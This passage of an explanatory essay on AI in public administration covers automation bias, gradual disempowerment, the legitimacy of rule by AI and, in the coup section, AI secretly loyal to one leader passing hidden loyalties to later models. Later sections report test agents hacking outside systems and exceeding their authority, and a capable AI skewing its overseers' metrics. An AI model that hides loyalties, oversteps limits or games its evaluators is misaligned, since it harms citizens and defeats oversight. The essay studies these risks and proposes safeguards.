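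Even with targeting, more than 37 errors a day get through, so it matters what the agency does with the ones it finds. If an outdated address file causes half of them, finding one could lead the agency to fix the file and prevent 20 a day. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) makes a similar point with a simulated market, in which AI agents recommended products to consumers while the platform and the sellers learned to exploit the agents' bias towards products in certain positions. When consumers ignored the AI and chose the best product themselves 10% of the time, the harm fell by 9%. It fell by 20% when they did so 20% of the time, and by 59% when they did so 50% of the time. The benefit was roughly proportional to how often consumers overrode the AI, whereas correcting the agents' bias would have improved every purchase.

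### How people respond to AI advice

The official in this example has so far caught every error put in front of her, but real reviewers miss some. AI advice also seems to make people less willing to admit that they are unsure.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

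Another experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 points to 76. Accuracy improved a little when participants won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, but those with AI still got only 17% right, compared with 33% for those without it. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared on the screen whether or not participants had asked for it. Even with money at stake, those who saw it declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without AI.

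Answering film trivia for ten cents is very different from reviewing files in a benefits office, where the system would be right far more often. But a reviewer has to admit that she doesn't know before she will telephone an applicant or pass a file to a specialist, and people in the experiment almost stopped saying that they didn't know.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they already thought well of AI. An agency that lets staff approve an AI's decision with one click but requires a written explanation for rejecting it will therefore get more approvals, even if the decisions are no better.

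Professionals seem less prone than other people to automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. The evidence of bias was much weaker for experts doing something close to their real job. Judges don't always follow algorithms either. According to *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one trial followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies found that people often overrode algorithms.

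A caseworker is an expert, but one who approves correct files all day may start to behave more like the online workers. Institutions adopt only systems that are usually right, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out, which makes the remaining errors hard to notice.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Both groups did an identification task and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's. Participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that.

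A reviewer can make things worse by overturning correct decisions. If she wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions she checks, random review corrects 0.4 errors a day and creates about two new ones. If she spends all her time on flagged files, she corrects 2.8 errors a day and creates 1.9. Under these assumptions, targeting changes the net effect of her review from a small harm to a small benefit. An agency that judged its human oversight by how often staff overruled the machine might count wrong reversals as successes.

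### Competition that penalises slower institutions

The agency has no rival, so it can keep as many caseworkers as its budget allows, but a company may not have that choice. Suppose two banks lend to small businesses. At one, a loan officer reviews every application, which takes four days. The other lets an AI decide in four minutes and accepts a few more bad loans. If borrowers prefer the quick answer, the first bank loses customers until it drops the review as well. Its directors may be right that the review is worth having, but they can't keep it unless the other bank has one too.

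Competition can lead companies to remove human checks on AI only if the AI's mistakes cost less than the delay the checks cause, and customers notice speed more than care. This has begun when managers defend removing a check by pointing to a rival, without evidence that the check was useless. If two competing banks stop having loan officers review the AI's decisions but still employ them, a rule binding both banks could restore the review without putting either at a disadvantage. The rule becomes harder to pass once the faster bank has grown large enough to lobby against it or can serve the same customers from another country.

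Congress can lose influence by being slow, even though it has no competitor that could take its voters. If an agency can draft a regulation in minutes while Congress needs a year to pass a statute, more of the country's rules will come from agencies. Governments also compete with one another, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states that keep people in charge of defence or economic planning to fall behind those that give AI more power.

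Some evidence of this pressure appeared in 2026, when the US transportation department was willing to accept AI-drafted rules that were merely good enough and JPMorgan used AI to get through its shareholder votes. But institutions that adopt AI too early can also lose out to competitors. The San Francisco shop run by an AI agent lost money, so neighboring shopkeepers had no reason to copy it. Institutions come under pressure only in tasks that AI already does about as well as their staff.

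### What states and companies need people for

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence and competition could together cause people to lose most of their influence over society, not just over particular offices and firms, even if no AI system tries to take power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people control institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or buying from somebody else. The second, which is less obvious, is that institutions can't function without people. American workers receive about 60% of national income as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly make things that people want and can afford. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and most need citizens who obey the law without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has been a major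 reason why governments built schools and extended political rights.

Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money. If the same 60% came from taxes on the profits of a few AI companies, the strike would cost it much less, and it would worry more about the companies leaving. This pattern already exists in states that depend on oil revenue, where a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' taxes can more easily ignore their demands. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who use some discretion when interpreting harsh rules.

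If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the companies that own it and pay everyone an income. That would maintain people's standard of living, but it may leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable but have little say. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

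Kulveit and colleagues would look for early signs of authority passing to AI by measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends unsupervised and the complexity of legislation. The first two would be informative if companies reported them. Legislative complexity is a weak sign because people found tax law incomprehensible long before AI. They also suggest compulsory human oversight and limits on AI ownership of assets, but expect these to be stopgaps. Companies will try harder to avoid restrictions that cost them more money. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing the transfer of authority, which would be easiest to prevent while governments and employers still need people.

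*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, argues that legal ownership would survive. People who own shares or land would still have an income when nobody earned wages, and a government could tax whatever AI systems earned. It also argues that the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would be unlikely to let themselves be pushed aside. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish a rival that broke an agreement. It gives a rough guess that everybody losing power even though developers have made AI do what they want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

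This is a strong reply to the claim that all people would lose power. It gives much less reason to think that most voters would keep theirs, because the notes accept that a small number of owners, executives and officials might end up with nearly all of it. A legal right to vote protects more people than a legal right to property, since people without shares can vote too. If elections still decided who governed, a majority could tax AI profits and share out the revenue. But a state that needed neither its citizens' work nor their money would have less to lose by cancelling elections.

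According to the notes, slow change gives people time to understand the problem and respond. Institutions adopt AI slowly, partly because of long security reviews like those in Congress. The delay helps if people use it to decide which jobs people should keep, but it also lets faster organisations gain an advantage.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the theory's gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people organising to resist their own decline. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He therefore expects upheaval before AI can replace most workers, with outcomes that differ from country to country.

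People will probably resist the transfer of authority to AI. State legislators in the US are already trying to rule out AI personhood, although no AI has seriously claimed it. But resistance may not restore anyone's influence. It could lead to sensible laws, or it could lead to riots and emergency powers. Riots and emergency powers would help a leader who wanted to escape the ordinary limits on his office.

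### Appointment by law

Formal appointment is the easiest path to see, because it requires a decree, a statute or a change to a company's charter. It can start when a government or majority shareholder has the power to change the rules and a reason to prefer a machine, such as public disgust with corrupt officials. A legislature might first give an AI a title and then let it recommend decisions. It could next let each recommendation take effect unless an official objects within 14 days, and finally abolish the right to object.

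The change to watch for is a rule that counts an official's silence as consent to an AI's proposals. Officials who are too busy or timid to act would then approve everything by default, whereas before the rule nothing would happen unless a person acted. The US telecommunications regulator already treats its own silence as approval of its private administrator's estimates, and the Supreme Court did not object.

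A legislature can formally take back power it has given to an AI with the same kind of vote that granted it, but in practice it also needs a human office to return the power to. If the AI's position is written into a constitution, or into a charter that only two-thirds of the members can amend, a minority can keep it there. Lawmakers could avoid this by making every such appointment expire after two years unless they renewed it.

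Governments have so far passed little authority to AI. Diella has a title but no powers, and SKAI's board seat is legally doubtful. Delaware's draft bill on companies managed by AI agents could matter more than either, because it would give real powers to little-known systems.

Formally giving an AI authority is more dangerous when an institution already depends on it. If an agency that awards heating grants has already lost its caseworkers, the legislature may legalise fully automatic decisions because nobody is left to review applications. Members would debate the bill and vote on it in public, but they would have little choice.

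### Seizure by a small group

In a coup, a few people take authority, whereas on the other three paths somebody with legal authority gives it up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators need other people. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to surround the parliament, officials to falsify the count and technicians to block the opposition's websites. Any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist.

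Suppose a president planning a coup needs 20 people in key positions to obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of one AI system hold all 20 positions and its developers have trained it to put the president's orders first, one successful instruction is enough. In practice, people's refusals are not independent, because soldiers are more likely to obey when they think everyone else will. A plotter can exploit this by making a coup look certain to succeed, and Forethought warns that an AI adviser used throughout the army could tell every officer at once that the coup had already succeeded.

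Forethought describes three developments that would make a coup easier. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, perhaps because he has insisted that the armed forces' systems obey their commander-in-chief. The second is AI that is secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, and the army could eventually buy one of them. The third is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. A plotter with such access could take over military robots that others had deployed, or build his own.

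All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. With such AI, a plotter could seize power while controlling only part of the army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions, as long as other units did not intervene. The plotter might not even need soldiers. A government with unlimited cheap AI labour could enforce obscure laws only against its opponents. Governments today often lack the staff to do this.

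An early warning would be a contract or set of instructions for an AI system that put one person's orders above the law, especially in the police, the army or an electoral commission. Citizens and officials have to act before such systems are in service, because afterwards AI will have replaced the people who could have refused those orders. The research group Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, requiring several senior officers to approve important military orders, buying AI from more than one supplier and letting outside auditors check it for hidden loyalties.

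These rules would be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the law is on their side, and an AI system designed to obey the law would have to choose between them. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expects the safeguards to stop people who would attempt a coup only if it were easy. A plotter would also have to trust his own AI systems, which might be able to keep power for themselves after seizing it for him. AI agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions.

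No known coup in 2025 or 2026 relied on AI in this way, but events did show that human staff can act as a check. An employee told a newspaper about errors made by the AI tool that President Trump's cost-cutting team used on federal regulations. An AI system doing that employee's job would not have contacted a reporter unless someone had designed it to. Congress buys most of its AI from one supplier. Forethought would forbid this kind of concentration in military systems, though Congress's chatbots don't command troops.

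### Overseers with AI of their own

AI can also help the people who are supposed to stay in control. A second AI could read all 4,000 of the heating-grant agency's decisions every day. If it caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct decisions, it would list about 111 files, 32 of them with errors. Three officials could check the list in a day and find those 32 errors, while one official choosing files at random would find 0.4 on average.

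The result depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If the second AI ran on the same model and could not detect 30 of the 40 errors, it would catch only about eight. The AI chief executive of Anthropic's office shop also ran on the same model as the AI it managed. Using a model from a different supplier would help, though less if both suppliers had trained their models on much the same text.

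It also matters who has the second system. Forethought wants legislatures and auditors to have AI as capable as the government's, but in the United States most of Congress's support agencies lag behind the executive departments in AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would apply the separation of powers to AI, so that people, the state, companies and AI systems check one another.

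Overseers also have to be able to act on what they find. The heating-grant agency could install an off switch to meet the Albanian Constitutional Court's demand for a way to suspend a suspect system. But using it would hold up 3,960 correct decisions a day along with the 40 wrong ones. Without caseworkers to take over, the agency would probably leave the system running.

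## Whether rule by AI could be legitimate

Legitimacy is the moral right to rule. A ruler can be competent, or powerful enough to make people obey, without having that right. If an agency's AI paid grants on time and in the right amount, citizens might not mind that nobody could switch it off. Those results would show that the AI was competent. The dispute over rule by AI is largely about whether enough competence could ever make a ruler legitimate.

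### The case for rule by AI

Legislators vote on bills they haven't read, and tired officials treat similar cases differently. An AI system could read every file and apply the rules consistently. It would have no relatives bidding for contracts and no election campaign to pay for. It could also read every letter from applicants for a heating grant, which no minister has time to do.

Integrity is hard to guarantee in a large human organisation. If 20 procurement officials each have a 99% chance of refusing a bribe, independently of one another, the chance that all 20 refuse is only about 82%. To raise that chance to 99.99%, each official would have to be about 99.9995% reliable. No ministry can recruit to that standard. Developers could test an AI system with a million simulated bribes before it started work, though it might behave differently when offered real ones.

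Even Danaher, a leading critic, concedes some of these advantages. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he accepts that algorithms could help understaffed tax agencies find evasion that their staff miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions could protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build the same bias into the code, but he thinks careful design could reduce that bias.

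The advantages also have limits. A consistent system repeats its mistakes in every similar case, as Robodebt did. Somebody can still bribe the person who writes the software's instructions, though not the software itself. If Hayek was right, the system would lack knowledge that people cannot put into writing.

Most of the benefits do not require AI to rule. A system with no executive powers could watch for misconduct by ministers, and large payments could require approval from both an official and an AI. Some supporters of AI in government prefer these arrangements to replacing leaders, because people and machines tend to fail in different ways. The case for letting AI rule therefore depends on what should happen when it disagrees with people. If AI only advises, a minister can ignore its better answer, and the country loses the benefit.

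### Decisions nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term. Algorithms can limit how people take part in public decisions just by organising the information behind them, without any machine seizing power. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when it improves results.

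Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The method is efficient, but workers can't find anything without the software. They know what the system is for but couldn't follow how it works. Danaher fears that citizens could end up in the same position with their government.

Knowing an AI system's purpose may be enough to make its decisions legitimate. A taxpayer might accept an audit because she knows the system picks likely evaders, even if she doesn't know what in her tax return triggered it. Danaher replies that the state would not be treating her as an equal, because she couldn't challenge the factors it had used against her. She needs to know more than the system's general aim, though she doesn't need to understand every line of code.

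Danaher doubts that human review would be a sufficient remedy. If nobody can put the system's reasoning into words, a reviewer has nothing to assess. If specialists can explain it, citizens have to take their word for it, which moves society towards epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If every citizen had an AI assistant to interpret the government's AI, they would depend on whoever built the assistants. Danaher adds that top human chess players may be poor partners for a computer because they second-guess it too often. Similarly, citizens might get the best results from their assistants by not thinking for themselves.

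He was writing about systems that find statistical patterns in data. A large language model can generate reasons for any decision in plain English, but those reasons may not describe how it reached the decision.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes two problems that people often confuse, opaque reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning. Reasoning is opaque if people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, as long as the judges were warned about its limitations. The program was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, although its statistics were simple enough to understand. A legislature could solve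 that problem by refusing to buy secret software, but it could do little about incomprehensible reasoning except keep systems that rely on it out of government.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of the duties rulers owe the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments. This may be right about the software, but a government that installs it still has its own duties. If the software refuses a widow's heating grant, the agency owes her an explanation.

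### Why being right is not enough

The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts even when everyone can follow their reasoning. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what is wrong with a patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

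Estlund thinks a claim to expertise supports authority only if it is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. If being right were enough, the followers of a true religion could impose their laws on everyone who doubted it. He doesn't count crazy or vicious views as reasonable, but he does count many that are merely mistaken. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he applied this test to giving educated people more political power. He argued that even after researchers allow for race, class and other known differences, a citizen could reasonably suspect that the educated share some bias nobody has noticed.

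The same suspicion applies to AI at least as strongly. Fulay and colleagues found that models asked to judge voters' interests moved towards their default positions on disputed questions. A citizen can reasonably doubt the system without proving that such a bias affects a particular decision.

Estlund still wants governments to make good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, a town could settle its disputes by tossing a coin, which is cheaper than an election and treats everyone equally. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he thinks the verdict was wrong, since trials tend to reach the right verdict and reasonable people can agree that they do. Democracy only has to be the most accurate of the procedures that all reasonable people can accept, even if other procedures are more accurate.

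Caplan pointed out that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but said that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason to rule than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. On this approach, incompetent people have no right to rule others, even if experts have no such right.

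Other critics object that at least one reasonable person will reject any given form of government, so Estlund's test would rule out democracy as well. The objection is serious because the test depends on who counts as reasonable, and Estlund does not fully define that. But a citizen who thinks a democratic majority foolish still has an equal vote and can try to change the result next time, while a citizen who distrusts a ruling AI would have neither advantage.

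### A better ruler that explains itself

Suppose the town with the $2 million budget gap hands its finances to an AI. For ten years the AI makes better decisions than the council did, by standards that nearly all residents accept. It also explains each decision accurately, on one page that anyone can follow.

These explanations address Danaher's complaint that people can't understand the decisions. Residents still can't change the budget, so his complaint that people can't take part still applies.

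The AI's record also weakens Estlund's objection. Ten years of good budgets would persuade many reasonable people that the system knew best. Estlund doubted that any group of citizens' claim to know better than others could pass his test, but handing the budget to an AI doesn't rank one resident above another, as extra votes for graduates would. If every reasonable resident came to accept that the AI knew best, Estlund's theory would seem to favour letting it decide.

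However, residents could agree that the past ten budgets were good and still disagree about the next one. Suppose the AI closes the library to pay for the main street and explains that more people use the street. A resident may understand this and still think the library matters more. She learns from the explanation how the AI ranked the two, but not why its ranking should count for more than hers.

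An objection based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom applies even if the AI always chooses well. For Pettit, being free means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. A slave with a kind master is not free, because his good treatment depends on the master's continued kindness. Residents who can't overrule or dismiss the AI similarly depend on it, and on whoever can alter it, to keep treating them well. Better decisions and clearer explanations do not reduce this dependence.

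Residents would also need to know whether the AI was still governing well. Rost warns that a system far more capable than its overseers could influence the measures they use to judge it. The overseers might also need the system's help to tell whether those measures captured what they cared about. The danger is smaller for a town budget because anyone can see whether the library is open. Rost thinks the most promising route to legitimacy is for people to judge an AI on its record, as they judge a central bank. This works only while people can assess that record independently.

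A single system would also remove the disagreement among officials that limits what a government can do. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), a liberal state depends on this internal resistance, and the framers of the US Constitution assumed it would exist. A government that needs more officials is more likely to have one who takes a bribe, but also more likely to have one who refuses to carry out an illegal order.

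Pettit's objection is much weaker if the town can dismiss the AI and still has people who can write a budget. But the AI is then a delegate with limited power rather than a ruler. A town can legitimately delegate a great deal as long as it can take the power back.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) doubt that people would take back power they had given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a typical person. If AGI governed well, people would be tempted to let it choose their priorities as well as carry them out. Lazar and Pascal expect people to neglect the controls their engineers had built, so democracy could end through inattention even if the AI were safe. This is less certain than they suggest, because there is evidence that experts often override algorithms. Still, an official who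 has seen only good decisions for ten years has little reason to stay alert.

### Whether AI keeps to its limits

Legitimacy is separate from trust. A legislature could have the right to delegate a task to an AI and still be foolish to do so, because the AI might not keep to the task.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. This happened partly because people had set up the tests incorrectly. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a planned release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Even Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, offered to hire a security guard, which it had no authority to do.

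Testers often choose difficult or unusual tasks, so these incidents do not show how often an agent would exceed its limits while handling heating grants. But even a low rate would matter in government. If an agent exceeded its limits once in 10,000 decisions, an agency making 4,000 decisions a day could expect two incidents in a five-day week. A benefits office would probably notice fewer of them than developers, who watch their agents closely during tests.

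Good decisions by an AI are weak evidence that it will stay within the limits of its authority. An official who reads applicants' medical records without permission has abused her position, even if she then makes better decisions about their grants. An AI trained to make accurate decisions could also read records without permission if nothing stopped it.

The agency should therefore enforce the limits outside the AI wherever it can. A bank account that rejects payments above a fixed sum is safer than an instruction not to make them, and an agent without access to medical records can't misuse them unless it breaks in. The incidents are a good reason not to give current agents broad public powers, but they are weaker evidence about future systems, which may be more reliable. Pettit's objection would still apply, though, to a perfectly reliable AI that nobody could dismiss.

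### What opinion polls can show

The most quoted survey on replacing politicians is IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*. It asked people how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51% were in favour, and support was highest in Spain, at 66%. People over 55 were mostly against. In China, 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed.

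The survey had 2,769 respondents in 11 countries, according to NBC Washington. If they were spread evenly, each country had about 250, and each national figure has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem. The question described the algorithm as one that would serve respondents' interests, which is the main thing a sceptic would doubt. The published results also show no option for the undecided.

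The same respondents were warier of AI making decisions that affected them directly. Only about a third of Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for decisions about their welfare payments or a work visa, and a quarter did for a mortgage. Some may have backed the algorithm in parliament to express their dislike of politicians. Europeans said that ending corruption would most improve their belief in democracy.

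A quarter of Europeans favoured AI decision-makers in the 2019 edition of the same survey, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). Support may not have doubled since then, because the 2021 question concerned only some seats in parliament. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that such surveys are hard to interpret, partly because people's ideas of AI vary and keep changing.

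The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs international consultations on AI, asked more specific questions of 1,103 people in 69 countries. One question was how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose having an AI decide for them and 8.4% chose having a human do so, while 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues as they decided for themselves. About two-thirds said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people. The participants were recruited online and 67% were under 35, so the results do not represent the world's population.

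Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, close to the 37% in *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's report on its 2025 consultations. Many people who think an AI would decide better apparently still don't want it to decide, so they seem to share Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss.

Even 90% approval in a poll would not amount to consent. A patient consents to a particular operation after hearing about the risks, and she can change her mind beforehand. Someone who answers a survey approves of a hypothetical system, takes on no obligation and can't consent on behalf of those who disagree. A referendum on a specific proposal would carry more weight, because voters would know the result was binding. But if later voters could not reverse the result, it would bind people who never had a chance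 to vote on it.

Estlund points out that most people have never consented to their existing government either. He suggests that a government can have authority over people if it would be wrong for them to refuse consent. Polls can help show whether reasonable people would accept an AI in some public role, but they cannot authorize the AI to take that role.

### Delegating on conditions

Legislatures already delegate to agencies that have more expertise and may drift from their original purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* draws on administrative law, which governs these agencies, for rules on when to delegate, what to delegate and which procedures keep the delegate to its purpose. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but the comparison also applies to the agency that awards heating grants.

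The legislature could start with a narrow mandate, such as letting the AI approve grants up to a fixed sum but not change the existing definition of "lives alone". Rost describes three ways a mandate grows: lawmakers add tasks because the system did the first one well, an emergency leads them to ignore the limits, or the boundary was never clear. The heating AI might next be given housing repairs, take charge of fuel supplies in a freezing winter, or treat a broken boiler as a heating matter when the law treats it as a repair.

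An independent court should enforce the boundary, because a body that can only object has little control. National parliaments in the European Union can formally object that a draft law deals with something countries should decide for themselves. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support, not because it accepted their objections.

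The agency should also have to give reasons for its decisions and test them. If the AI refuses the widow because another adult, her son, is registered at her address, staff can delete him from a copy of the file and run the AI on it again. If the AI still refuses her, that reason was false or incomplete. An appeal should go to a person who can change both the decision and the rule behind it. When she wins, the agency should look for everyone else it refused for the same reason, since most of them will not have appealed.

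An expiry date forces the legislature to decide again whether it wants the arrangement. Ancient Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have won his war and resigned after 16 days. Rost notes that such limits worked because other Romans could hold a dictator to them, whereas modern emergency powers have often outlasted the emergency. For the heating agency, the law could require staff to run the service without the AI for a week before each renewal. If they couldn't, legislators would know that they had no real choice but to renew.

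The agency could also use two systems from different suppliers and send cases to an official when the systems disagree. This would make it easier to drop either supplier, but the agency would have to pay for both, and the systems could still make the same mistakes.

Rost imagines an AI that far exceeds human abilities and governs under a limited mandate, subject to regular renewal. He tests it against six requirements for good government, including legitimacy, accountability and people's ability to correct the system. He finds deep problems with four of the six and thinks better institutions might solve two of these. His requirements come largely from democratic theory, so a ruler that people cannot understand was always likely to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not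 that a superhuman AI could have passed them.

His analysis is more useful for choosing safeguards. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and a government can eventually replace her. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, these checks could all weaken at once, because each depends on someone being able to judge the AI's work. Stated reasons and appeals also depend on that ability, but payment caps and expiry dates depend on it less. A legislature that can't assess an AI's decisions should therefore rely more on caps and expiry dates, and delegate only work that its own staff could take back.
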